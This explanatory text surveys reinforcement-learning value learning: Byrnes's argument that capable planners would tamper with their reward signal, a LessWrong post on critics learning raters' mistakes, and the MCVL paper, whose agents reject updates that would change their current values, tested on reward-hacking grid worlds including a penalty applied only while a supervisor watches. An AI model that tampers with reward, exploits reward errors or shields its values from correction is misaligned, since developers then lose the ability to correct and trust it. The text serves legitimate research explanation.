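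The post treats this improvement as a danger because people make mistakes when they give reward. Suppose a rater has false beliefs about 5% of the questions and rewards answers that match their beliefs. A critic that assigns high value to true answers mispredicts the reward in those cases, and each error lowers the value it assigns to honesty. A critic that assigns high value to whatever the rater believes makes no such errors. Learning then closes the gap between value and reward by making the agent pursue the rater's mistakes. The post suggests that developers might stop training the critic before this point, deliberately keeping some value error.

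A LessWrong post argues that progress in reinforcement learning need not make values more accurate. It compares the critic with the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where a generator produces images and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Developers want good images, and a discriminator that perfectly fulfilled its supposed purpose of not being fooled would give the generator nothing to learn from. Similarly, developers want an agent that does its job, and they may prefer a critic that underestimates some rewards. The post argues that a planner whose values predicted reward perfectly, including the reward from tampering with the reward signal, would almost certainly try to tamper with it.

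The author expects that stimulating a certain part of his brain all day would feel extremely important while it lasted, yet he feels no craving for an electrode. Knowing about the reward has not changed how much he values it, and he is glad of that.

A commenter replied that researchers mostly train agents in settings where the agent cannot touch its reward mechanism. A method could therefore look better and better in tests and still produce an agent that tampers with its reward mechanism once it can. In experiments, more capable learners have not always had more accurate values. Larger networks played Atari better but produced impossible values more often, and the ordinary critics in Shan and colleagues' experiments did not become more accurate with size. These agents did not plan with a world model, so they are weak evidence about agents that do.

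### What happens to the critic after training

Byrnes's argument applies fully only if the agent still consults its value function when it acts. Agents differ greatly in this respect:

| Agent | Use of value estimates after training | Effect of a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained with PPO | Usually none, since only the actor writes the answer | Whatever the actor learned from it |
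| Q-learning agent | Chooses the action with the highest value | Direct, one action at a time |
| Planner that scores imagined futures | Chooses the plan with the highest score | Direct, and the search favours overestimates |

When developers train a language model with PPO, they normally discard the critic and deploy the actor. The actor may not pursue what the critic rates highly, since an actor in CoinRun ran straight past the place to which its critic assigned the highest value. Developers could keep the critic and use it to choose between candidate answers, in which case its errors would again directly affect what the system does.

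*What Values May an AI Learn?* notes that current language models have no separate world model, actor and critic, and that they start from human reasoning, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice. Byrnes similarly attributes most of their abilities to imitating human text, and regards reinforcement learning agents as a profoundly different class of algorithm, so the good behaviour of language models does not reassure him about planning agents. By the same reasoning, his argument about planning agents is not evidence that today's language models have hidden goals in a critic.

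The danger also depends on whether the agent keeps learning. Once training ends, a wrong estimate stays wrong, but the agent no longer faces automatic updates that it might want to prevent, only retraining or replacement by its developers. Byrnes expects brain-like systems to learn continuously because they must be able to assign values to new ideas. The commenter on his threat model doubted this, arguing that developers were moving towards long training before release and that a system trained on enough variety could pick up new ideas without changing its weights.

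Continual learning corrects ordinary errors, but Byrnes points out that it makes the agent's values harder to inspect. An engineer who has checked them would need to check again as they change, and pausing the agent each time would put a careful company at a disadvantage.

Byrnes has suggested a design that would make correction faster. The agent would learn dozens of separate predictions, such as how much food or pain a plan will bring, and a simple formula would combine them into a score. A developer could read the predictions and change the formula with immediate effect. This arrangement could explain why salt-deprived rats approached a lever they had always avoided. He admits he has no detailed plan for which predictions to include.

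### An agent that screens its own updates

An agent's tendency to protect its present values could be useful if those values are good. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduces MCVL, a method designed to give agents this tendency. An MCVL agent learns from a new experience only if its resulting behavior would be acceptable according to its present estimates.

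The agent first trains on experience without reward hacking. From this it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward of a single action, and a set of action values. When a later reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same amount, but includes the new experience in only one copy's training. The program then runs both copies for a number of steps and scores their behaviour with the original agent's estimates, using the same kind of formula as a planner. If the copy trained on the new experience scores lower, the program discards that experience and restarts the episode.

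Opryshko and colleagues proved what this check guarantees if the scores are never more than ε from the true return under the intended reward. The program then rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With ε = 3, it always catches a loss of 7 but may accept a loss of 5. The size of ε depends on two errors:

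ε ≤ [(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)] × error of the reward model + γⁿ × error of the action values

In most of the grid worlds, γ was 0.95 and n was 30, so the limit is about 15.7 times the largest error of the reward model plus 0.21 times the largest error of the action values. The formula assumes an accurate world model and enough test runs. Running the copies for more steps reduces the influence of bootstrapped values but lets more errors in predicted reward add up.

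The researchers tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, training each agent ten times. In every task, the agent could earn reward without doing what was intended. In one, the agent was supposed to push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gave 5 points each time the agent pressed it. In another, a robot arm could earn 50 points by staying in a small region for 15 steps instead of reaching its target. Ordinary agents learned to exploit these rewards, while agents with the check did about as well at the intended task as agents trained on the true reward.

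A simpler safeguard, freezing the reward model after its initial training, explains much of this success. Opryshko and colleagues also removed the check and let the agent learn from the frozen model's predictions. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in a task where the shortest path crossed a forbidden cell that brought a penalty only when a supervisor was present. Nine of ten agents did worse there than the worst agent trained on the true reward, whereas agents with the check did well. In the remaining task, watering tomatoes, the comparison was unfair because the check used a world model unaffected by a misleading bucket. One of the ten simulated ants with a frozen reward model also exploited errors in that model, and its predicted return rose far above the possible maximum while its real performance collapsed.

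The program has to look further ahead than one training step, because comparing the agent before and after a single step did not reliably prevent hacking. The agent's behaviour changes only after the critic has begun to assign the trick a higher value, and by then the program can no longer rely on the critic's estimates to reject it. Looking further ahead slows training, and the simulated robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as they did without the check.

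The researchers programmed the agents to screen updates using their present values. The results show that this screening can succeed, but not whether a planning agent would start protecting its values this way by itself.

The method also depends on the values it protects. Without the initial training, an agent using it did no better than an ordinary agent. Increasing the number of supervisors in the grid from one to ten changed only what the agent saw, but it made the predicted rewards inaccurate, and the check missed more of the harmful experiences. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor starting point can entrench bad preferences.

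Suppose the can-collecting robot used this method after training in buildings where every can was in the kitchen, and its reward model had learned to predict points for being in kitchens. In a new building, it finds a can in a meeting room and earns an unexpected point. The copy that learns from this would spend more time in meeting rooms, and the robot's current estimates would score that behaviour low, so the program would discard the experience. It could also discard fruitless visits to the kitchen, because a copy that learned from them would spend less time in the place the robot values most.
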